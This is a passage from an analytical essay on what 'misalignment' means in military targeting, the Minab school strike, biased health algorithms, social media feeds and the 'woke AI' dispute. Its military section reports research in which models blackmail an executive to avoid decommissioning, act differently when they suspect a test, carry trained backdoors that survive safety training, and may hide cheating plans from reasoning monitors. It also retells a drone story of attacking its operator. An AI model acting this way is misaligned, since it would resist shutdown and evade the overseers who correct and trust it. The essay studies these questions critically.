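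The drone's attacks on its operator and the communication tower also make sense only if it may fire unless somebody stops it. If it needs a human's permission to fire, neither attack provides that permission. The War Zone raised a version of this problem, asking whether the drone could rewrite its own limits and why its designers had deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. A drone that learned by trial and error would also need a simulator in which it could destroy operators and towers, and would have to try doing so by chance. The outcome is plausible for a badly designed system, or for one that can reason its way to a plan it has never tried. Hamilton didn't describe the design in enough detail to tell whether the Air Force might build either.

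Later writers mostly included the correction, but it did little to weaken the story. Stratton and Kehrt, writing later in 2023 for The War Horse, a news site about the military, opened with the drone and reported the Air Force's denial. They added that Hamilton's comments "didn't preclude the possibility of such a scenario", then turned to the Pentagon's request for $1.8 billion for AI. They left out the tower. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a reposted magazine article, also begins with the drone, but says only that Hamilton "seemed to describe" a simulation. Jabberwocking's *When AI goes rogue* doubted the correction because Hamilton had spoken repeatedly of training and of a simulation with unexpected results. This objection to the wording was reasonable, but the blogger offered no evidence that a test took place. In one way the correction made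 the story harder to refute, since there was no longer an actual test whose records could contradict it.

### What military writers mean by alignment

The technical term "alignment" has also entered official documents. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Pentagon. In a passage headed "Speed Wins", the Department of War (2026) told them that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, but the lexicon of the department's AI office defines it in terms of how far a model's behaviour and outputs represent human preferences or values. Under that definition, both a drone that attacks its operator and a chatbot whose opinions its users dislike are misaligned.

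The rest of the strategy makes it fairly clear that Hegseth wanted AI deployed faster and used more. He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deploy AI, and said their future funding would depend largely on measures of usage and "mission impact". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. None of these measures expressly tracks alignment. Deployment speed and usage are also proxies for military advantage, and they can be gamed like any other proxy.

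The most careful response to that sentence is *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Off Target* calls the strategy's urgency appropriate. It uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that a system pursues the objectives its operators intend, and it separates misalignment from ordinary unreliability. An example of unreliability is the 1991 timing error in a Patriot battery's software that let through an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Better software would have helped. But if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them. The fault may also stay hidden in testing until conditions change. And a misaligned system is more likely than an unreliable one to push steadily in one direction, and even to work against people who try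 to correct it.

The CNAS paper reviews experiments by others, most of them AI developers, and includes no tests of its own. In June 2025, Anthropic placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and could use this as blackmail to avoid being decommissioned. CNAS reports that leading models regularly resorted to blackmail, but gives no percentages. It also reports objections, including the researchers' own admission that so many cues to misbehave would rarely occur together in practice. As of March 2026, CNAS judged that models had misbehaved more severely in experiments than in actual use, although OpenAI had found GPT-5 knowingly inventing facts and citations in conversations chosen to resemble real ones.

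Other results bear on whether tests can be trusted. In some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers had created the behaviour on purpose, the experiment does not show how often it arises by accident.

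CNAS warns of a procurement problem that resembles the drone's second step. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes find plans to cheat in it. If the government rejects every model with such plans in its reasoning, developers may train models not to write them down, which does not stop the cheating. CNAS therefore recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would contain it. It also suggests buying models from at least two independent developers.

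No experiment in the paper involved a fielded military system, and CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether a military setting makes models misbehave more. CNAS suspects it might, because war produces unfamiliar situations, enemies try to deceive the system, and there is evidence that models pick up bad behaviour from stories in their training data. Because of that evidence, CNAS warns that the "trope of military AI turning against its operators" may add to the danger. If so, every retelling of Hamilton's story adds a little to the problem it describes, though nobody has measured how much.

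In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), the American military lawyer Benjamin Zeskind reviews a book mainly about bias and teaching machines human values, and applies it to weapons that choose their own targets. He sees the difficulty in the orders such a weapon would have to follow. A commander's intent can change from day to day and may reach subordinates in a single phone call. The weapon would also have to obey the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Two otherwise identical strikes may differ in legality because of facts that nobody can see on the battlefield. Lawyers avoid putting numbers on such judgements, but a programmer would have to, and Zeskind asks whose values the numbers would reflect.

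This version of the problem would arise even with a perfectly obedient weapon that accepted correction, because nobody knows how to write the instruction it would need. Zeskind's remedies are to keep a human involved and to design systems that avoid irreversible actions when they are uncertain. His argument about training is weaker. He writes that reinforcement learning requires a great deal of failure, which for an armed aircraft means real strikes and dead civilians. Most of that failure could happen in a simulator, and Hegseth's strategy includes a project to build better simulators. Zeskind could then object that the simulated war may not resemble the real one, a point he makes separately when he argues that data from past wars is a poor guide to the next.

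*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, comes closest to the original parables. Zweibelson treats alignment as the control of a superintelligence, and expects present techniques to fail once nobody can understand how the machine works. He borrows Bostrom's phrase "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that has behaved well stops doing so, and reprints a graph adapted from Urban's blog. "Nuclear weapons do as they are told", he writes, whereas artificial general intelligence can turn on its operators.

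The article opens with a scenario in which policymakers have ruled that no such machine may harm a human being. In May 2030 the American machine takes control of the country's defences, and its Chinese rival responds within 12 hours. The two machines destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, which returns people, whom neither machine can directly harm, to seventeenth-century conditions. As in the story of the drone and the tower, a machine forbidden to do one kind of damage does another, here on a much larger scale. Zweibelson writes much more about power and resistance than about where the wrong goal comes from. He also wants the democracies to reach superintelligence first, preferably a year or two ahead of China, and then use the lead to reduce the risks. This would address his fear of China better than his fear of the machine, since he argues that even its owners may be unable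 to control it.

Hegseth's ranking of the two risks means something different to a reader of each of these works, so a general who receives the order has to guess which meaning he intended. If alignment means control of a superintelligence, almost no gain in speed could outweigh the risk of getting it wrong. If it means translating the law of war into software, whether speed is worth the risk depends on the weapon and the mission. If it means the values a chatbot expresses, an officer who uses one to summarize maintenance records might reasonably not care.

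### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, count at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Other counts go up to 175. People suspected almost at once that AI was involved. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other data and can suggest targets. Anthropic's model Claude was running inside Maven and, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

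Of the commentary on the strike, *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026), an essay published six days later, comes closest to calling it an alignment failure. Salvaggio argues that a company's efforts to give its model good values count for little if a government can commandeer it, as the Trump administration had threatened to do with Anthropic's. He also thinks that language models make violence easier to contemplate by describing it in smooth abstractions. He does not argue that a model with the wrong goal chose the school, and both complaints would apply even if no missile had gone astray. He objects to the generals' purposes, and under the definition CNAS uses, a model that does what the generals want is aligned.

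Other writers were more certain that AI was to blame. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* took official silence about Maven as proof that it was involved, on the grounds that otherwise "they'd deny it". GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* noted that people had begun to blame AI when things went wrong, even without evidence that anyone had used it.

Most of the reporting suggests that the strike relied on an old record. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials explain that a fixed site like the Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab would have come from a target list the United States had built over decades. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. If anyone had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list. The information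 was not hard to find, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes, but did so in a digital tool with no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and a government auditor had pointed out the problems in 2020. Some accounts describe ignored warnings. That description fits the auditor's warning but not the analyst's note, which never reached commanders.

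In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed people, not AI, for the strike. Over-reliance on AI was among the causes reported in September, when Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review that remains unpublished. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says officials involved in the review named four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Its headline mentions only AI. On the French site Developpez.com, the headline of *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but the summary beneath it says that excessive use of Maven contributed.

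The evidence does not settle the dispute. A charge of over-reliance on AI is a criticism of the people who relied on it, so the review's finding and the account from Albergotti's sources could both be true. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only displayed an entry that was already on the list. It is also unclear whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the military had put off a related intelligence review. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* says that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

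Even so, reporters have established enough to compare the strike with the parables. Hamilton's drone had its operator's exact location, and more accurate information would have made it more dangerous. At Minab, a correct database entry would probably have saved the school. The fault was false information about a building, which a system with good goals would also have passed on. The strike does not fit misalignment under CNAS's distinction either, because greater capability makes misalignment worse, whereas a more capable system might well have spotted the school. Over-reliance resembles the premise about resistance to correction in that human control fails in both cases. But no system had to resist human control at Minab. According to published accounts, people either did not look closely enough or looked at old pictures.

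The cause matters because the possible fixes compete for money and attention. If the old record was to blame, the Pentagon should connect its databases and finish replacing the one from the 1980s, which is routine work that requires no progress in AI safety. If staffing and haste were to blame, it should restore the people who used to check. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a programme begun in 2022 that hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and which the Pentagon under Hegseth has since dismantled. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan.

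Crootof also argues that putting a human in the loop, the remedy Zeskind and many others recommend, is not enough on its own. The USS *Vincennes* had humans in the loop in 1988, when its combat system labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. The crew believed the label despite data that contradicted it and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. Crootof wants a decision process designed around the known weaknesses of people and machines, and compensation for victims so that accidents cost the institution money.

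Albergotti draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that AI might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts agree and would like software to check every target automatically against public maps. That makes sense for this error, because a search would have found the school. The general case for more AI is weaker. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the military's early use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, though that doesn't prove that the AI caused the rise. According to Pentagon data reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. However, those figures measure object recognition in images, whereas the missiles at Minab hit the building that the database listed as the target.

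Treating the problem as one of alignment leads to different remedies. Salvaggio imagines a "pacifist AI", trained on carefully chosen texts, that would refuse to make war easy, but he admits that commercial and political incentives make it almost completely implausible. CNAS's red teams and independent evaluators are more practical, and the Pentagon may well need them for the autonomous systems it is planning, but neither they nor a pacifist AI would have corrected the entry for the school.

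Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, proposes a rule that does not require choosing between the diagnoses. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system involved would be suspended from similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The government would also have to explain publicly what the system did. The rule would work only if the military knew which of its strikes had involved AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), published ten days after Minab, quotes a military spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" this.

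## Is a biased algorithm the same kind of failure?

The record at Minab was false, and even a targeting system with the best goals would have passed it on. Some biased algorithms fail in the opposite way. They have accurate data and do their assigned job very well, but their makers assigned the wrong job. This is also the first premise of the misalignment parables, so anyone who wants to treat bias and catastrophe as one problem has good reason to start with these algorithms.

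### A health program that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Manufacturers seldom let outsiders see how such software works, but this team had the program's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

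The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure need fairly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

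The manufacturer had trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But cost measures the care people receive, and Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. They cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues turned to earlier research for other explanations, including transport, childcare, distrust of medicine and doctors' attitudes.

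If two patients have the same four conditions, but one patient's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $8,200, a perfect predictor of cost will always rank the second patient lower. More accurate predictions would not help, and neither would hiding the patients' race, which the program already did not use.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected automatically. To estimate the effect of the bias, the team ran a simulation that replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%. No working program has achieved that share, and the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a program would have to forecast. When the team trained new programs on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group depended on what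 the program predicted. It was 14.1% for total cost, 21% for avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7%, nearly double the first figure, for active chronic conditions.

Human review achieved much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. By the paper's test, this difference could easily be due to chance.

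The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, and left the rest of the program unchanged. The new target cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

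Later work has made this kind of bias easier to look for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has developers check whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. It also describes a stroke model whose predictors included sinusitis and screening for colon cancer. Neither is relevant to strokes, but both are common among people who use a lot of health care, so use of care can stand in for need even when the target is right. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool that identified the less biased target from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Hospitals still have to decide to use such tools, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reported that there was no agreed standard quantitative method for checking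 programs already in use.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The mistake is much older than machine learning. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described how organizations make it in an essay titled "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for publishing research. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) echo his title in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, where they argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is distinct from other kinds and harder to detect. Anyone who checked the health program's predictions of cost, for instance, would have found them fair.

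Kerr's professors are closer to the parables than the health program is, because they understand what the university hopes for and change their behaviour to earn the reward. The program only forecast costs and did nothing to make its forecasts come true.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) discusses fairness and catastrophic risk together. Its introduction starts with language software that had absorbed gender stereotypes and a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, then turns to a boat-racing AI that circled collecting points and never finished the race. Christian knew that different groups of researchers worried about present harms and future dangers, but he presented them as working on the same question of how to make systems that learn do what people actually want.

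The health program supports his explanation of the failure, because its developers chose a convenient proxy and the program did what they specified. It offers less support for his remedy. The researchers could read the program's target, and publishing the variables that algorithms optimize, as the Third Way memo proposes, would have exposed the problem. Replacing the target was straightforward once the researchers had persuaded the manufacturer, but a superintelligence with the wrong goal might resist having it replaced.

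Stronger optimization also matters less in the hospital case than in the stories about misaligned AI. The hospital's proxy was biased from the start, so a weaker program would have been no safer, whereas the paperclip factory's count of clips was a good proxy until the software made the wire too thin.

### Bias with other causes

A wrong target is only one source of bias, and the remedy depends on the source. When the hospital study came out, Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explained that more data can correct a problem in the data, while a mistaken assumption in the program calls for an audit.

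Unrepresentative data can bias a program even when its objective is correct. *Digital health promotion* gives the example of heart trials that recruited men in preference to women. A program trained on data from those trials might be designed to detect heart disease in everyone and still miss it in women. Its developers would need to recruit more women, and rewriting the objective would not help.

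Labels can also record past discrimination. Police forecasting software predicts recorded crime, and police record more crime where they look harder, so the forecasts can send officers back to districts they already watch closely. Obermeyer and colleagues treat this as the same mechanism as the cost label, and in principle it is. But the hospital could have used its patients' diagnoses as a better label, whereas no police force has a complete record of crime. Surveys of victims might fill some of the gaps. Otherwise the police may have to stop using the forecasts to direct patrols.

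Uneven deployment can do harm even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose a face-matching system wrongly flags one person in 1,000, whatever their race. If a city uses it to scan 50,000 people in one district and 5,000 in another, it will produce about 50 false matches in the first and five in the second. To fix this disparity, the city has to change where it puts the cameras.

Some discrimination is deliberate. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused it of programming its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. By the commission's account, the software did what the employer wanted, so this was misuse. Calling it misalignment would suggest an accident and make the employer seem less responsible. The remedy was to enforce the law against age discrimination.

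The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts that bias deserves so much attention. In his 2020 *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the most popular examples come down to the fact that neither algorithms nor humans can satisfy several conflicting definitions of "unbiased" at once. No choice of objective removes such conflicts. But hospitals used the health program to find the sickest patients, and it passed over many of them in favour of healthier ones, which is a different problem.

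### Faults outside the software

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that real failures come from institutions as much as from objectives. They compare three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, with what had gone wrong in practice. The 2016 paper is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results.

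In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review what operators were doing and intervene, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that they "rarely did so" and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the car's Autopilot could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The parables are about machines that disable the off-switch, but this driver could have taken over at any time and instead relied on the automation.

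The third example is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. It adapted badly to new evidence. After a promising drug trial that included only four lung cancer patients, doctors revised their guidelines for treating the disease, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the project closed. The guidelines were a poor proxy for experience with patients, so the parables fit this case better than they fit the car crashes. Raji and Dobbe draw a more practical lesson, that some tasks are unsuitable for machine learning. Watson did better with genetic data, which are structured and consistently recorded.

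Their most serious objection is that some harms are not accidents, because people who control a system can choose values that they know will hurt others. Netflix, for example, exposed customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and then faced a class action over privacy. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have compromised otherwise. A recommender that serves the company but harms its subscribers is still aligned with its developers. The same is true of the health program if its purpose was to save money. Care management was partly meant to reduce costs, so whether the program was misaligned depends on whose wishes count.

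The paper has only a handful of cases, which its authors picked to match existing categories, so it cannot show how often institutions are to blame. Both kinds of explanation can also apply to the same case. If Uber's software had recognized the pedestrian, the lax supervision would have done no harm that day, and better supervision might have made up for the software. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) explains the hospital case similarly. It suggests that data scientists may not have realized how unequal access to care would affect a cost proxy, that compliance staff may have been unable to audit for it, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect poor treatment in the past. The article treats the finding as specific to one hospital, overlooking that the manufacturer replicated it nationally, but its diagnosis is plausible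 because a competent institution would have questioned the target.

Dobbe (2025) returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. A better objective for the AI would not have made Uber's managers check on their drivers, which matters to anyone deciding where to spend money.

### Are social media feeds misaligned?

Of the systems in everyday use, online recommendation feeds look most like the machine in the parables. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, Wolchover (2020) followed Bostrom's paperclip story directly with YouTube, which she cited as evidence that misaligned AI had become "an issue far sooner than expected". She repeated a researcher's report that YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after the researcher watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies.

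Russell made a stronger claim in his BBC Reith Lectures than he did to the Senate. Computing's *Social media* reports him saying that a feed algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind, to get more reward. On this view, it makes people more predictable because predictable people are easier to keep engaged. For Russell to be right, feed algorithms must optimize for something other than what users want, change users' minds, and do so because those changes increase the algorithms' reward.

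There is good evidence that the feeds' target differs from what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest from accounts they followed. Users then rated the tweets without being told which list each came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. This is a proxy failure of the kind Russell describes, although the survey measured immediate reactions and not lasting changes. A feed based on what users said they wanted would have contained less anger, but it might have had the drawback of showing more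 posts that agreed with their existing views.

Whether feeds change people's minds is less clear. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a chronological feed or the platform's algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the platform. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the site more, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 42.5% of their policy priorities were ones Republicans consider important, compared with 37.8% among users who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither group became measurably more hostile to the other party or changed its own party loyalty.

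Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them afterwards. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the survey missed. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, this helps explain why turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election left political attitudes unchanged in an earlier experiment. The parables tend to merge resistance to correction with lasting effects, but this algorithm's effects lasted even though it did not resist correction, since users could switch it off whenever they liked.

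Other results support a weaker version of the claim about polarization. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in people's feeds on X. As Gauthier and colleagues summarize it, this affected how users felt about the other party. So the order of posts can polarize people, even though seven weeks of X's actual algorithm had no detectable effect of that kind. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026) looked at a debate as a whole and estimated that a chronological feed would consistently make it less segregated, an effect that surveys of individuals could miss. The estimated effect on engagement was mixed, with an increase in about a third of the months. Later evidence gives less support to the story Wolchover told about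 YouTube. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for them.

The claim is weakest on motive. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of clicking on a calm post and a 20% chance of clicking on an angry one, but seeing the angry post would raise the chance of a click on the next angry one to 50%. A system that ranks by the next click shows the calm post. A system that plans two steps ahead shows the angry one, because 0.2 + 0.5 is more than 0.3 + 0.3. Only the second system picks a post because of how it will change the user. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one, which does not require this kind of planning. According to CITRIS, a University of California research centre, a Berkeley team that included Russell found that some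 recommender systems do learn to shift preferences. But the team worked with simulated users, so the finding shows what such a system could do, not what the large platforms are doing.

A feed can come to change people's habits even if its software does no planning, because companies test versions of their algorithms against each other and keep those that bring users back. People also adapt to feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes the effects of feeds as emerging from design and behaviour together, and notes that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. It is also uncertain whether the results on X were a mistake. Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, so the conservative tilt could be a by-product of chasing engagement or something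 the owner was happy with. An earlier study found a similar tilt before Musk bought the company, which is some evidence that it was a by-product.

Alexander observed in his review that *Human Compatible* makes superintelligence sound respectable by starting from feeds, deepfakes and bias. He worried that if the claims about these harms turned out to be exaggerated, people would have a reason to discount the larger claim about superintelligence. It is safe to say that feeds optimize a poor proxy for what users want, but the claim that they already manipulate minds to make them predictable goes well beyond the experiments.

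### Are corporations the real paperclip maximizers?

If the planning takes place in the company, the paperclip story may describe the company itself. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued this in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with Musk's version of the story, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that this machine does what every technology start-up wishes it could do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He added that it lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. People have insight, he argued, but capitalism does not reward executives for using it. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car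 loans and recovered the loans from their earnings.

Chiang concluded that technologists had imagined "a devil in their own image", and that the real danger was the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. He thought the technologists' fear was probably sincere, and did not accuse them of inventing it as a distraction. He has since become more worried about AI itself. According to NAB Amplify, he now considers it dangerous because it increases the power of capitalism, but remains unconvinced that it will develop goals of its own.

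In his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander accepted the comparison between corporations and superintelligences. Both are non-human optimizers, and both can know what people value without acting on it. Facebook's employees know that friendships away from the screen matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. However, he rejected the inference that superintelligent AI is impossible because it resembles something familiar. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also noted that the fear of superintelligent AI did not begin in Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and the technology billionaires took up the idea later.

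Alexander's logic is clearly right, because a resemblance between two dangers does not make either of them unreal. If anything, the resemblance suggests the danger from AI is real, since societies have struggled for centuries to make companies serve the public, even though companies are made of people who can refuse orders, leak documents or go to prison. Chiang did make one argument about AI itself, that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could as easily describe a mathematician who only proves theorems. Alexander's post does not answer this directly, but instrumental convergence is a partial answer, because a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with everybody else's computers.

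But much of Chiang's essay is about corporations, and that part of the argument still holds. Large companies plan broadly, and many fight regulation in court and in parliaments. They are closer to the paperclip maximizer on the five premises than any biased algorithm is, although governments can still fine them, break them up or close them. In the table, "partly" means a premise holds only in a weak form.

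| Case | Wrong goal | Strong optimization | Broad planning | Resistance to correction | Power to prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health program that predicts cost | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Heart program trained mostly on men | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Police forecasts from recorded crime | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Face matching aimed at one district | No | Partly | No | No | No |
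| Recruitment software with an age limit | No | No | No | No | No |
| Uber's test car | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Watson's cancer adviser | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Social media feed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Large corporation, as Chiang describes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

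## How did the stories enter the dispute over "woke AI"?

Elon Musk, whose example of a strawberry-picking AI opens Chiang's essay, also tells a misalignment story about gender. In it, developers teach an AI that nothing is worse than misgendering (referring to transgender people as a gender they do not identify with), and the AI kills everyone so that it can never happen again. The story grew out of a question people asked a Google chatbot in February 2024. In July 2025, President Trump cited the chatbot's answer in an executive order against "woke AI", a hostile term for models that favour progressive views on race and gender.

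### From a chatbot's answer to an executive order

According to the Daily Dot, ChatGPT was asked in 2023 whether it would utter a racial slur to prevent a nuclear war, and it said this was never permissible. By February 2024, Google's new model, Gemini, was already being criticized for its pictures. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (Douthat, 2024) described African and Asian faces in German uniforms from about 1943, and said Gemini refused to draw groups specified as white but would draw others. Users then asked Gemini a similar question, whether someone should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, if that would stop a nuclear apocalypse. According to *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (The Week, 2024), it replied, "No, one should not misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse".

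On 25 February Musk called this "extremely alarming" because Gemini would be at the heart of every Google product. He was objecting to Google's politics and its reach. Douthat had gone further the day before. He wrote that Gemini was an amusing blunder if chatbots remained a kind of improved search engine. But its makers thought they were building something nearly godlike, and he expected things to end badly for everybody if "fools and commissars" summoned a demigod. He worried about who would choose the machine's values, and did not suggest that the machine would take them too literally.

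Elon Musk brought the stories into the dispute. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* records him describing, on a podcast dated 28 February 2025, an AI programmed to regard misgendering as the worst possible thing, which reasons that "we'll just annihilate all humans". He told the story again on Joe Rogan's podcast on 31 October. *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI* (Smart, 2025) quotes him asking listeners to assume that the AI "becomes omnipotent" and saying that "if you eliminate all humans then no-one can get mis-gendered". In a variation, the AI insists that everyone be diverse and executes Musk and Rogan.

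Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, between the two recordings. The order gives three examples of what it opposes. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, another would not celebrate the achievements of white people, and a third told a user not to misgender anyone "even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse". The order names no company, but Gizmodo's *Can ‘MechaHitler’ Pass Trump’s Anti-Woke AI Test?* connected the examples to Gemini. The order also says that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "poses an existential threat to reliable AI".

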